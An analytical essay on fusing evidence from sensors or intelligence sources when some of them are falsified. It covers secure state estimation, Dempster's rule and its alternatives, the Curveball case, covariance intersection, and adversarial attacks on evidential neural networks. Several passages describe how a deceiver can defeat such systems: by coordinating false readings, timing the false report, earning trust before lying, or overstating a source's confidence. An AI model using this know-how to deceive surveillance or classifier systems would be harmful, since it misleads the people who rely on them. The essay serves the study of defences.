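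Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, argues that an analyst can often recover the state even when more than half of the sensors are false. Suppose six sensors measure one quantity and read 10, 10, 40, 55, 70 and 90, and at most four are false. At least two are intact and must agree, and 10 is the only value that appears twice, so the true value is 10. The analyst can recover it even though the attacker controls four of the six sensors, because the false readings disagree with one another.

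Liu tested this on a simulated system with six sensors, four of them false, in which each sensor could determine the state alone. The method calculated a candidate state from each sensor. The two intact sensors gave the same state and the four false ones gave four different states, so the method identified the correct state.

The method fails if the attacker makes enough candidates agree on a false state, and in this example two would be enough. Liu considers that very hard, because the attacker must know the system's equations, solve them for suitable false values and insert those values at the right times. But an attacker who knows the system can do it simply by inventing one fictitious object, calculating how it would move, and making each sensor he controls show what it would measure of that object. Tan and colleagues generated the false readings in their simulations this way. The false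 signals in Liu's example were mostly large constants and waves unrelated to any possible motion.

Liu also claims that the older condition was too conservative, and that a system need only be s-sparse observable to correct s false sensors. But the proof establishes only that the true state will be on a list of candidates, not which candidate it is. The half-the-sensors limit therefore still holds against an attacker who coordinates his false readings, though Liu's method can help if the readings aren't coordinated.

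A second method in the same paper checks candidate states against the equations of motion and discards those that don't follow from one another over time. American analysts exposed the Soviet bunkers in much the same way. But a false signal that describes a physically possible journey will pass the check.

Tan and colleagues' controller chooses an action that would be safe in every state that remains plausible, rather than trying to identify the true state. They simulated an unstable system with 11 sensors, five of them false. Although fewer than half were false, recovery of the true state was not guaranteed, because that would have required 11 sensors to observe each part of the state and only nine did. An ordinary controller let the system leave its safe range, while the controllers that allowed for every plausible state kept it inside.

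Checking every combination would take too long, so the team's faster version also guards against some states that the readings rule out. It stayed safe but departed further from the action the operator wanted. The simulations had no sensor noise, and the team chose a system for which a safe action always existed.

An intelligence service could apply the same principle to the object that might be at kilometre 0 or kilometre 100. It could send drones to both places and delay any decision that depends on the answer. This takes time and aircraft, so a deceiver who only wants to cause delay may still succeed. But in some crises, no action is safe under every explanation. If one explanation is that missiles are about to launch and the other is that the launchers are decoys, waiting and striking can both be disastrous.

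### Do the assumptions hold in intelligence work?

The theorem requires an upper limit on the number of false sensors. An engineer can sometimes derive one from the design of the system, for instance by counting the sensors that an intruder could reach through one network. An intelligence service has no comparable plan showing which sensors the adversary can reach, so it must estimate the limit from other evidence, which the deceiver tries to influence. One decoy may also cause several sensors to give false reports at once.

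An analyst who underestimates how many sensors could be false can confidently accept a wrong answer. If he assumes that at most two of five sensors are false and they read 10, 10, 40, 40 and 40, the method returns 40. If three are false, the true distance is 10, but he can't tell that from the readings. In 1944, the Germans would have been wrong to estimate that most of the channels reporting from Britain were intact.

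Even without a known limit on the number of false sensors, an analyst can calculate how many would have to be false for a conclusion to be wrong. Suppose each of three channels can tell a launcher from a decoy without error unless it is false. If all three indicate a launcher, the conclusion is wrong only if all three are false. If two indicate a launcher and one doesn't, two false channels are enough to make it wrong. The analyst can report that number with the conclusion and then investigate whether the adversary could plausibly have reached that many channels, which is often easier than estimating the probability that the whole picture is a deception.

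The set of false sensors must also stay the same. If an adversary recruits an agent's handler or learns to imitate a radio halfway through an operation, the analyst has to count every channel that was false at any time in the period. Averaging out noise requires many readings, but a longer period gives the adversary time to reach more channels.

The equations of motion are a bigger difficulty. Control theorists can include steering commands in the model because an engineer knows what his own controller has ordered, but an intelligence service doesn't know what a launcher's driver has been told to do. If the analyst knows only the launcher's top speed, a false report is consistent with the equations as long as it puts the vehicle within driving distance of its last known position. Some sources don't fit the equations, such as an agent's report of "several large vehicles", which can't be written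 as a row of the matrix C.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the target plays no part in the deception. The attack a(t) changes the readings, while the object moves according to A and the intact sensors measure it correctly. With an inflatable launcher, the sensors correctly measure its shape, heat and radar echo, but someone wrongly concludes from those measurements that it can fire a missile. The analyst can fit this into the theory by treating each channel the decoy fools as a false sensor, but a decoy that fools every channel leaves no intact sensor to reveal the deception.

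The coalition's feint off Kuwait doesn't fit even with that adjustment, because no sensor readings were false. The deception was about what the ships were going to do, which was not part of the state the Iraqi sensors measured.

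## What different rules of combination do with one falsified source

Control theorists look for a group of sensors whose readings are consistent with each other. Many decision-level fusion systems use a simpler method, taking a set of probabilities from each source and combining them all with one formula. Under some formulas, a single false source can overturn any number of true ones, while under others it contributes only a small share of the result.

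Suppose five sources report on a vehicle that is really a launcher. Each gives probabilities for launcher, decoy and nothing, in that order. The four intact sources give 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The adversary makes the fifth give 0, 0.1 and 0.9.

### Five sources and one lie

Multiplication is the method used earlier to combine three flags, extended to more than two options. If the options start out equally likely and the sources' errors are independent, the software multiplies the five probabilities for each option and rescales the results to add up to 1. The launcher gets 0.9⁴ × 0, which is zero. "Nothing" also gets zero, because the intact sources gave it a probability of zero. The decoy, which every source put at only 10 percent, gets 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. Since no other option is left, rescaling raises its probability to 1.

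Averaging gives the launcher 0.72, the decoy 0.10 and "nothing" 0.18. A source can't move any score by more than its own weight, here 0.2, but that can be enough to hide a launcher. If the alert threshold is 0.8, one falsified source would suppress the alert by lowering the launcher's average from 0.9 to 0.72. Averaging also gives up much of what Jones wanted from extra channels. Five independent sources that each give 0.9 still average 0.9, while multiplication raises the probability to 0.99998.

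The median takes the middle value for each option, which gives 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the same result as if no source had been falsified. When the intact sources differ, the adversary can shift the median a little. If they give the launcher 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95, he can set the median only between 0.7 and 0.8. Medians don't always form a usable set of probabilities, though. If three sources are each certain of a different option, every median is zero.

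A related rule, the truncated mean, discards the most extreme reports and averages the rest. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) proves that this is the best rule for one measure of error when some experts are truthful and others adversarial. But it also finds that even the optimal rule is vulnerable to adversarial experts when there are fewer restrictions on what the experts can know and report.

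Dempster's rule, named after the statistician Arthur Dempster, works with masses instead of ordinary probabilities. A mass function divides a total of 1 among sets of options, so a source can express ignorance. A radar that detects a vehicle but can't tell a launcher from a decoy might put 0.8 on "launcher or decoy" and 0.2 on "unknown", the set of all three options. To combine two sources, the rule multiplies each mass from the first by each mass from the second and assigns the product to whatever the two sets have in common:

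m(B) = [sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over all pairs where X and Y have exactly B in common] / (1 − k)

k = sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over all pairs where X and Y have nothing in common

The conflict k is the share of the products that contradict each other, such as "launcher" from one source and "nothing" from another. Dempster's rule discards that share and divides what remains by 1 − k, a step called normalisation, so that the masses add up to 1 again. If every source puts all its mass on single options, the rule gives the same answer as multiplication. In the example, k is 0.99999 and the result is again a decoy with certainty.

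Discounting reduces a source's influence before the combination. An analyst who considers a source 90 percent reliable multiplies its masses by 0.9 and assigns the remaining 0.1 to "unknown". The fifth source then gives 0, 0.09 and 0.81, with 0.1 on "unknown", and no longer rules out a launcher. Dempster's rule now assigns 0.06561 to the launcher and 0.000019 to the decoy before normalisation, and 0.9997 to the launcher after it.

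That calculation assumes the analyst knows which source to doubt. He usually doesn't, but discounting all five sources by 10 percent works almost as well.

| Rule | Launcher | Decoy | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Dempster, false source discounted by 10% | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0 |
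| Dempster, all sources discounted by 10% | 0.995 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

Discounting every source limits how much any one of them can affect the result. After the discount, an intact source favours "launcher" over "nothing" by about nine to one, and the false source favours "nothing" by the same ratio. The false report therefore cancels one true report, and the other three still favour "launcher". The next table shows the launcher's score as the adversary takes over more of the five sources and makes each give the same false report.

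| Rule | No false sources | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication or plain Dempster | 0.99998 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Dempster, all sources discounted by 10% | 0.9996 | 0.995 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

The median and the discounted rule both fail when the false sources become a majority, which is the limit control theorists found for five sensors measuring the same quantity. Plain multiplication fails with just one false source, and in this example it makes the combined system easier to deceive than any one of the intact sources.

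No rule is safest in every case, because the same five reports could have a different cause. Suppose the vehicle is an inflatable decoy that fools four channels, while the fifth, a radio receiver, correctly detects no traffic from a missile crew. Multiplication then gives the right answer, and the median gives the wrong one. A rule that stops one source from overriding the other four does so whether that source is right or wrong. To choose between the two rules, the analyst has to judge whether the adversary is more likely to have deceived one channel or four.

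### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1979. In his example, two doctors examine a patient. The first assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the second assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. Only the tumour has support from both doctors, so Dempster's rule concludes that the patient certainly has one. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* describes this kind of influence over the result as the rule's "dictatorial power".

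Dezert and Smarandache, in *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*, attribute the problem to the rule itself and prove that it doesn't depend on the particular numbers or on having only two sources. If every option but one gets a zero from at least one source, the remaining option ends up with certainty, however little support it had. In the launcher example, a hundred intact sources would protect no better than four. An adversary can also make the rule fail completely by having the fifth source put all its mass on "nothing". Every option then has a zero from at least one source, and the formula divides zero by zero.

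Defenders of the rule blame the inputs. A probability of zero means something is impossible. If the first doctor is right that it can't be concussion and the second is right that it can't be meningitis, a tumour is the only possibility left. Doctors are seldom so certain, and the result changes sharply once the inputs allow for error. If 1 percent of the mass in each doctor's report is moved to "unknown", meningitis and concussion get about 49 percent each and the tumour about 1.5 percent. R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a worked example for statistical software, draws on a 2005 paper by R. Haenni and gives odds of 50 to 1 against the tumour with revised inputs.

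Dezert and Smarandache reply that both doctors may be equally reliable but know different diseases. They accept discounting when there is prior information about reliability, but not as a way to fix a bad result afterwards. *DSmT*, a paper on their alternative theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original unsolved.

Zadeh and Ralescu (1986) take a third view in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, arguing that some bodies of evidence should not be combined at all. Under their test, two sources can be combined only if one population could have produced both sets of figures without any member having contradictory entries. The two doctors fail this test, as do the intact and false sources in the launcher example. When options exclude one another, sources pass only if they give identical probabilities. In Zadeh and Ralescu's own example,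 a pair fails because one source gives two options probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 and the other gives them 1/3 and 2/3. A fusion system that applied this test would rarely combine anything, and an adversary could stop it from combining sources by introducing a slight disagreement.

For deliberate deception, the defenders of Dempster's rule diagnose the problem better. The mistake is to accept a zero from a channel that an adversary might control, since the zero implies that the channel could never give this report about a real launcher. Replacing Dempster's rule with standard probability wouldn't help, because ordinary multiplication produces the same false certainty. Smarandache and Dezert, in *An Introduction to the DSm Theory*, concede that where masses come from objective probabilities, probability theory is sufficient without Dempster's theory or their own.

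Replacing the zero with a small value still requires a number that nobody can measure well. Suppose the false source gives the launcher 0.001 instead of zero and lowers its value for "nothing" by the same amount. Multiplication then gives 98.5 percent for the launcher. If the source gives 0.00001 instead, the result is 40 percent. Brodzik and Enders (2011), in *A case of combination of evidence in the Dempster-Shafer theory*, note that small non-zero values ease Zadeh's problem, but they doubt that such an arbitrary fix is desirable.

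Brodzik and Enders also show that conflict can distort results without any extreme inputs. Applied to the launcher, their example has one source giving "launcher" 1/4 and "decoy or nothing" 3/4, while another gives "launcher or decoy" 1/2 and "nothing" 1/2. If both describe the same probability distribution, the launcher must have 1/4, the decoy 1/4 and "nothing" 1/2. Dempster's rule instead gives them 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7 respectively. This is a fair reason not to read the rule's output as a probability. It is a weaker objection to using the rule to combine separate pieces of evidence, because Brodzik and Enders treat the two reports as partial descriptions of a single fixed distribution that the analyst is trying to work out.

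### Where else the conflict can go

The alternatives differ mainly in what they do with the mass that Dempster's rule discards. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* and *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compare several of them on a milder version of Zadeh's case, in which each source gives 0.9 to its preferred option and 0.1 to the shared third option. The last column below shows the results of applying the same rules to all five launcher reports at once.

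| Rule | What it does with conflict | Milder Zadeh case | Four true reports and one false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Discards it and rescales | Third option 1 | Decoy 1 |
| Smets | Keeps it as a separate quantity | Conflict 0.99, third option 0.01 | Conflict 0.99999 |
| Yager | Moves it to "unknown" | Unknown 0.99, third option 0.01 | Unknown 0.99999 |
| Dubois and Prade | Moves it to "one or other of the options in conflict" | First or second option 0.81 | Launcher or nothing 0.59, any of the three 0.31, launcher or decoy 0.10 |

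Dezert and Smarandache's hybrid rule gives the same results as Dubois and Prade's in these cases, but their later rules divide each conflicting product between the options that produced it. In the milder case, one of these later rules, PCR5, gives the first two options 0.486 each and the third 0.028, which is close to the result of averaging.

All of these rules avoid false certainty about the decoy. But under Yager's rule, a single false source can turn four strong reports of a launcher into almost total ignorance, which suits an adversary who only wants delay. Dubois and Prade's rule preserves more information, since nearly all the mass remains on sets that include the launcher, and most of it is on sets that exclude the decoy. An analyst would know that the main question is whether there is a launcher or nothing, and could send a drone to find out.

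Yager's rule has another weakness if the software applies it to reports one at a time. If the false report is in the first pair, the three later true reports mostly offset it and the launcher ends with 0.89. If the false report comes last, the launcher ends with zero and "unknown" with 0.89, so an adversary who knows the rule would wait to send the false report until the true ones are in.

### An alarm that normalisation erases

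The conflict k in the launcher example is 0.99999, a strong sign that at least one source is wrong. But after the rule divides by 1 − k, its output is the same as if five sources had all assigned their full mass to a decoy and k had been zero. A system that passes on only the final masses loses this warning. Smets's rule retains k, and any other system can do the same by recording it before normalisation.

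Deciding when k is high enough for an alarm is harder. Dezert and Smarandache ask why an analyst with a threshold of 0.70 should reject a result at 0.7001 and accept one at 0.6999, and they find no theoretical basis for any particular threshold. k also measures the doubt within each report, so it can set off an alarm even when the sources agree completely. Five intact sources that give identical figures of 0.9 and 0.1 produce a conflict of 0.41, and twelve produce 0.72, which is above the 0.70 threshold.

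An adversary can hide a lie in this background. Suppose three intact sources each give "launcher" 0.6 and "decoy" 0.4. Multiplication gives the launcher 77 percent, and k is 0.72. If the adversary changes one report to 0.3 and 0.7, the launcher falls to 49 percent, but k rises only to 0.78. The system now prefers "decoy", and an alarm set at 0.8 does not go off. Small lies work best when the true evidence is weak. With the four strong sources from the first example, a fifth report must give the launcher at least about 46 percent to keep k below a threshold of 0.7, so it barely changes the result.

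Schubert (1996), in *Specifying Nonspecific Evidence*, made better use of conflict. He was working at Sweden's defence research establishment on a system for analysing reports of submarines. The reports came from several unconnected sensor systems, and none specified which submarine it concerned. Two reports might conflict because a submarine would have had to travel too fast between them, or because a sensor on the route had detected nothing. Schubert's method sorts the reports into groups, one for each submarine, to minimise conflict within the groups.

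It then tests each report by removing it from its group. If conflict falls from c to c*, the evidence that the report doesn't belong is (c − c*) / (1 − c*). For the five launcher reports, this gives 0.99998 for the false source and 0.9 for each intact one. The false source correctly ranks highest, but the intact sources also score high because almost everything conflicts while the false report remains in the group.

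A report that doesn't fit one submarine may fit another, or may be the first sign of a new one. Schubert therefore treats a report as probably false only if it conflicts with every group and there is good reason to think that no further submarine exists. The stronger that evidence is, the more the method discounts the report. If the number of submarines is uncertain, a deceiver can exploit this rule, because a false report that contradicts all the others can be taken as a sign of another submarine instead of being treated as suspect.

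Another way to expose a small falsification is to create conditions in which it would have to become larger. Tian, Li and Zhong (2026), in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, add small deliberate changes to a drone's steering commands. They choose the changes so that the readings expected with intact sensors differ more from those expected under each possible attack. The method worked in simulated attacks on satellite navigation and lidar, but it requires some sensors that the defender knows to be secure. It also requires control of the vehicle's steering, which an intelligence service doesn't have when it is observing the other side's launcher.

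### A source that earns trust before it lies

Discounting depends on an estimate of the source's reliability, and an obvious basis for that estimate is the source's record. A common formula divides the number of correct reports plus one by the total number of reports plus two. A new source starts at 0.5 and, if all its reports are correct, reaches 0.90 after eight reports and 0.99 after 98.

An adversary who controls a source can build that record deliberately. Suppose the false source from the first example is combined with only one intact source, and the analyst discounts the false source according to its record. If its reliability is 0.90, the probability of the launcher is still 83 percent. If its reliability is 0.99, that probability falls to 45 percent and the decoy becomes the more likely answer. After the lie is discovered, the formula lowers the source's reliability only from 0.99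 to 0.98.

The adversary also chooses which true information to give away. A double agent can report accurately on many minor movements and lie only about the invasion. A source's accuracy on minor questions is weak evidence about its next report if that report matters far more to the adversary than all the earlier ones did.

*Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (2015) studied the on-off attack, in which users who report on whether a radio band is free alternate between honest and false reports. Under heavy attacks, trust scores greatly reduced the damage on the study's main measure. But they also raised the rates of both false alarms and missed detections, because the system had fewer reports to use after filtering out most of the attackers.

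Trust scores can work well when most sources are uncompromised and the attack is persistent. In *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025), attackers made two agents in a network report objects that weren't there. This raised a common measure of error for those agents from about 1.2 to above 7. Fusion that estimated how far to trust each agent and each reported object cut the error by 76 percent on average.

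Such systems must decide which past reports were correct. If they judge this by agreement with the other sources, coordinated deception can lead them to trust the wrong ones. When three of five sources are false, those three will confirm one another's reports, and the two intact sources will lose trust every time they contradict them. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) points out that a corrupted sensor usually has no access to what the other sensors observe or report. A state hiding its own launchers has a large advantage over such a sensor because it already knows what the other sensors are meant to detect.

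Discounting treats an unreliable report as uninformative, but a liar's report can contain information. *Relevance and truthfulness in information correction and fusion* extends discounting to sources that may be lying. If the analyst knows that the fifth source always reports the opposite of the truth, its 0.9 for "nothing" becomes 0.9 for "launcher or decoy" and supports the intact sources. An adversary who learns of this correction can defeat it by starting to report the truth.

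### Networks that estimate their own reliability

In the methods above, the analyst decides how far to trust a source, but evidential neural networks calculate this from the input. For K options, the network gives each one a non-negative amount of evidence e. The belief in an option is e/S and the uncertainty is K/S, where S is the total evidence plus K. With three options, 27 units of evidence for a launcher and none for the other two, S is 30, the belief in a launcher is 0.9 and the remaining 0.1 goes to "unknown". A poor image should yield little evidence and so have little influence when Dempster's rule combines the results from several networks.

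An adversary who can alter an input can also alter the reliability the network calculates for it. Suppose two intact sources each have 27 units of evidence for a launcher and a falsified one has 27 units for "nothing". The combined belief in the launcher is 91 percent. If the adversary raises the falsified source's evidence to 2,997 units, its uncertainty falls to 0.001 and the combined belief in "nothing" becomes 91 percent.

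*Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested how such systems behave under attack, using six public datasets in which several "views", or sets of features, describe the same object. For each test item, the researchers picked one view at random and altered it in ten optimisation steps, by at most 8 parts in 255. The table shows the accuracy of four existing evidential methods and the team's own, RDML, on one dataset of face images and one of clothing images.

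| Method | Faces: normal → attacked | Clothing: normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| TMC | 91.9% → 17.8% | 95.4% → 31.3% |
| ETMC | 93.8% → 40.3% | 96.2% → 74.9% |
| ECML | 93.7% → 41.6% | 95.2% → 18.3% |
| TMNR | 89.7% → 73.7% | 94.3% → 42.6% |
| RDML | 97.8% → 89.0% | 99.0% → 91.2% |

Wang and colleagues also compared the uncertainty that ECML reported for the faces. Under attack, accuracy fell by more than half, but the reported uncertainty also fell when it should have risen. An analyst who relied on it would have trusted the model more under attack, even though it was wrong more often.

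RDML learns from attacked examples to separate features that look reliable from those that look altered, tries to repair the altered ones, and gives less weight to those it can't repair. It did much better on these two datasets, but on scene photographs its accuracy still fell from 74.4 to 48.7 percent. The test used the same kind of attack as RDML's training, so a different attack might do more damage. Simply adding attacked examples to the training of older methods had mixed results. It raised ETMC's accuracy under attack from 13.5 to 42.7 percent on the scenes but cut it from 40.3 to 1.5 percent on the faces.

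A more direct remedy is to cap the evidence from any one source. *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026) builds this cap into its model and proves that it prevents the unstable behaviour in Zadeh's example. With three options and a cap of 27, every source must leave at least 10 percent on "unknown". This has the same effect as discounting every source by 10 percent, which left the launcher at 0.995 after one false report.

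The paper claims robustness to adversarial changes, but it proves only that the combined result can't change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the evidence. With M sources and a cap of E, that multiple is ((E + K) / K)ᴹ, which is 100,000 for five sources, a cap of 27 and K = 3. Since probabilities range only from 0 to 1, this bound rules out almost nothing. The cap is useful because it stops one source from overriding the rest.

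Other researchers have tried to make the uncertainty harder to manipulate. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) trains a classifier against attacks designed to distort its evidence as much as possible, instead of attacks that only change its answer. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) penalises evidence for wrong answers during training. A stronger penalty made a model more uncertain about attacked images, as it should be, but also less accurate.

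Evidential fusion doesn't always justify its extra complexity. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) found that Dempster's rule had no advantage over standard fusion for detecting drones. Evidential training improved the result on one classification test by 4.8 percentage points, but in a tracking test it produced 290 boxes on frames that contained no drone, compared with 80 for ordinary training.

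## Whether the channels are really independent

Capping or discounting each source stops one false report from overriding the rest, but it doesn't help when one cause makes most of the supposedly separate sources wrong together. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

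In intelligence analysis, channels can share the same source of error at the scene, in the reporting chain or in processing. One decoy may fool every sensor that observes it, several agencies may repeat one informant, or one model may process every feed.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose a decoy has a 10 percent chance of fooling each of three channels. If the failures are independent, the chance that it fools all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. Now suppose a fifth of each channel's failures come from a cause that affects all three at once. That cause alone makes all three fail 2 percent of the time, about twenty times as often as if the channels were independent.

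Reliability engineers often write the shared fraction as β. If a decoy fools each of n channels with probability p, the probability that it fools all of them is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Adding channels shrinks only the second term, so even a small β matters. If one failure in a hundred is shared, three channels fail together about 0.2 percent of the time, double the rate for independent channels.

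In the earlier search for 100 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, each channel flagged 90 percent of launchers and 10 percent of other vehicles. The table shows what happens if a fifth of the false flags have a shared cause and the channels' errors on real launchers stay independent.

| Channels, all of which must flag the vehicle | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share that are real launchers |
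|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent | 73 | 10 | 88% |
| Three with a shared cause | 73 | 203 | 26% |
| Four with the same shared cause | 66 | 198 | 25% |
| Three with a shared cause, plus one outside it | 66 | 20 | 76% |

In the second case, an analyst who assumes the channels are independent will calculate 88 percent, but the correct figure is 26 percent. Adding a fourth channel with the same weakness makes the result slightly worse, because it misses seven more launchers and removes only five false targets. A fourth channel without that weakness removes nine-tenths of the false targets.

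### One object in front of every sensor

Optical and radar satellites use different wavelengths and equipment, but both respond to a vehicle's shape, so a fuel truck with a long cylindrical tank may look like a launcher to both. A radio receiver doesn't respond to shape, so its mistakes about that truck have other causes. Which sensors are fooled together depends on the type of deception. A transmitter that imitates a missile crew could fool two intercept stations without affecting either imaging satellite. Similarly, one false navigation signal can mislead many ships at once.

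A set of sensors therefore has no fixed β. Tests on ordinary vehicles measure how often the channels make the same mistake by accident. A deceiver tries to raise that figure, and a decoy that imitates every signature the sensors measure would bring β close to 1. Cao and colleagues did this to a camera and a lidar by changing the shape of a traffic cone, the one property that both sensors recorded.

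### One informant, almost a hundred reports

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons and reported that it had mobile facilities for making them. Both claims were wrong. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of an inquiry the president ordered, traced the claim about mobile facilities almost entirely to one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball.

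A foreign intelligence service questioned Curveball and passed the results to the human intelligence branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency. That branch sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. Three other people supplied one report each.

| Source | Reports on mobile facilities | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Almost 100 | CIA withdrew them as fabricated in May 2004 |
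| Second asylum seeker | 1 | He recanted in October 2003 |
| Source linked to an Iraqi exile group | 1 | Agency warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator |
| Fourth source | 1 | Details classified |

The October estimate attributed its judgment to "multiple sensitive sources", which hid how much of the evidence came from Curveball. The WMD Commission found a similar problem in the president's daily briefings, where a steady run of articles on one topic seemed to confirm a claim even when they all came from the same source.

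A program that counted reports would have made the error worse. If it gave each of 100 reports a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 and multiplied the ratios as though the reports were independent, the combined ratio would be nearly 14,000.

Circular reporting occurs when information from one source returns by another route and looks like confirmation. A second foreign service received Curveball's reporting and told the CIA in April 2002 that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, but both foreign services continued to back his reporting officially. Their support did not amount to two independent confirmations, because both were relying on the same man.

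The circular corroboration continued after the invasion. In May 2003 the CIA cited two captured trailers as evidence of a biological weapons programme. Curveball identified components in photographs of the trailers that were similar to those he had described. The trailers seemed to support his story, but they looked like weapons plants partly because of his testimony. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for producing hydrogen.

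The warning about the exile-linked source failed because the Defense Intelligence Agency announced that he was a fabricator but never withdrew his report. Analysts began using it again within two months, and it contributed to the October estimate.

One separate channel, satellite imagery, did contradict Curveball. It showed a wall across the route that he said the mobile facilities used. The imagery was independent enough to expose an error, but analysts set it aside. Some treated the wall as further evidence of Iraqi deception, suggesting that Iraq had put it up temporarily to fool the satellites.

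CIA officials later disagreed about how clearly Germany had warned them. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, reports CIA official Tyler Drumheller's account that a German representative privately expressed doubts about Curveball in autumn 2002. According to George Tenet, then head of the CIA, the representative later denied calling Curveball a fabricator and said he had warned only that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify. Even that milder warning contradicts the impression that Curveball's claims had broad support.

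*From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on how to weigh testimony, recommends tracing each report back through everyone who passed it on. If several chains meet at one person or organisation, the analyst should count the reports that came through that bottleneck as one. The essay defines sources as independent if no information passes between them. When two people who have not communicated give the same answer, coincidence is a very unlikely explanation if the answer is a seven-digit number, but quite likely if it is "yes" to a yes-or-no question.

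People can also agree without communicating because they want the same thing. Many of the general claims about Iraqi weapons came from opponents of the regime, who stood to gain from foreign intervention. *From Unreliable Sources* argues that their agreement was therefore likely whether or not the weapons existed. Checking phone records for contact between them would not have revealed this shared motive.

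NATO's grading scale for intelligence reports gives its top credibility grade to information that is certain to come from a different source than existing reports. For the next grade, the quantity and quality of earlier reports can make up for doubt about their independence. Almost 100 reports from one fabricator could meet the quantity condition.

### When a tracker counts the same data twice

Tracking software can also count the same information twice. *State Estimation* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which a Kalman filter combines an estimate with a copy of that estimate and treats the copy as independent. The estimate stays the same but its variance falls by half, so it appears more precise even though no new information was added.

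The overconfidence grows when two stations keep exchanging estimates. Suppose both start with the same radar estimate of a launcher's position, with a typical error of 1 kilometre. One station sends its estimate to the other, which combines it with its own and sends the result back, and so on. The claimed error is 707 metres after the first combination, 277 metres after the fifth and 83 metres after the tenth, although the real error is still 1 kilometre.

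False precision also makes the system give too little weight to new evidence. A fresh, independent position with a typical error of 1 kilometre should get half the weight in the next estimate. After ten exchanges, the filter would give it less than 1 percent. If the original position was false, a sensor that had not been deceived could do little to correct it.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that unknown correlations arise when engineers combine tracks from separate filters, run decentralised networks or reuse maps. It recommends covariance intersection, a rule that combines two estimates without requiring anyone to know how their errors are related. Call the estimates x_A and x_B and their uncertainties P_A and P_B. In more than one dimension, each P is a covariance matrix, which records the uncertainty in every direction. The rule is

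P⁻¹ = ωP_A⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P_B⁻¹

x = P(ωP_A⁻¹x_A + (1 − ω)P_B⁻¹x_B)

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually sets it to make P as small as possible. Ordinary fusion of independent estimates adds the two inverse matrices in full, but covariance intersection takes their weighted average, so it can't count the same information twice. If neither original estimate understates its own uncertainty, the combined estimate won't either, however their errors are correlated.

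Covariance intersection loses precision when the estimates really are independent. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example with two estimates that both have a variance of 1. Ordinary fusion would reduce the variance to 0.5, while covariance intersection leaves it at 1. If the estimates describe a single number and one is more precise, covariance intersection keeps that one and discards the other.

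The rule is more useful when sensors are good at different things. Suppose one sensor locates a launcher with a typical error of 1 kilometre east to west but 10 kilometres north to south, and another has the opposite strengths. Covariance intersection gives an error of about 1.4 kilometres in each direction. Ordinary fusion would give 1 kilometre if the sensors were independent. The service loses some precision but still gets a far better position than either sensor provides alone.

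Covariance intersection protects against double counting, but it doesn't protect against false reports. Suppose an accurate sensor puts a vehicle 10 kilometres away with a variance of 1, and a deceptive one puts it at 40 kilometres with a reported variance of 0.25. Covariance intersection chooses the estimate with the smaller reported variance, so it gives 40 kilometres, while ordinary fusion would give 34. A deceiver who can set the reported variance therefore has more influence under covariance intersection than under ordinary fusion, even though covariance intersection is meant to be more cautious.

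Recording where data came from can recover some of the lost precision. *State Estimation* describes a refinement called split covariance intersection, which separates error that may be shared from error known to be independent. Suppose two estimates each have a variance of 1, of which 0.2 may be shared. The method gives a combined variance of 0.6, close to the 0.5 they would have if fully independent. The equivalent for an intelligence service is knowing which part of a report rests on an image that other agencies also used.

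### How separate tools come to share a model

Covariance intersection requires estimates with stated uncertainties, but many shared errors in machine learning start inside the model that produces the estimate. Training a large image model from scratch takes a lot of data and computing, so developers often start with a backbone, a pretrained model that turns an input into a list of useful numbers, and add a small component for each task.

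*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shows how widely developers can reuse such a backbone. It tests 16 encoders, the networks that produce these numbers, on nine sets of satellite and aerial images. The tasks include finding cloud, classifying land, mapping fields and outlining buildings. The encoders are frozen, meaning their internal settings stay the same from one task to the next. If an encoder's output doesn't distinguish a launcher from a fuel truck, no component that receives only that output can tell them apart.

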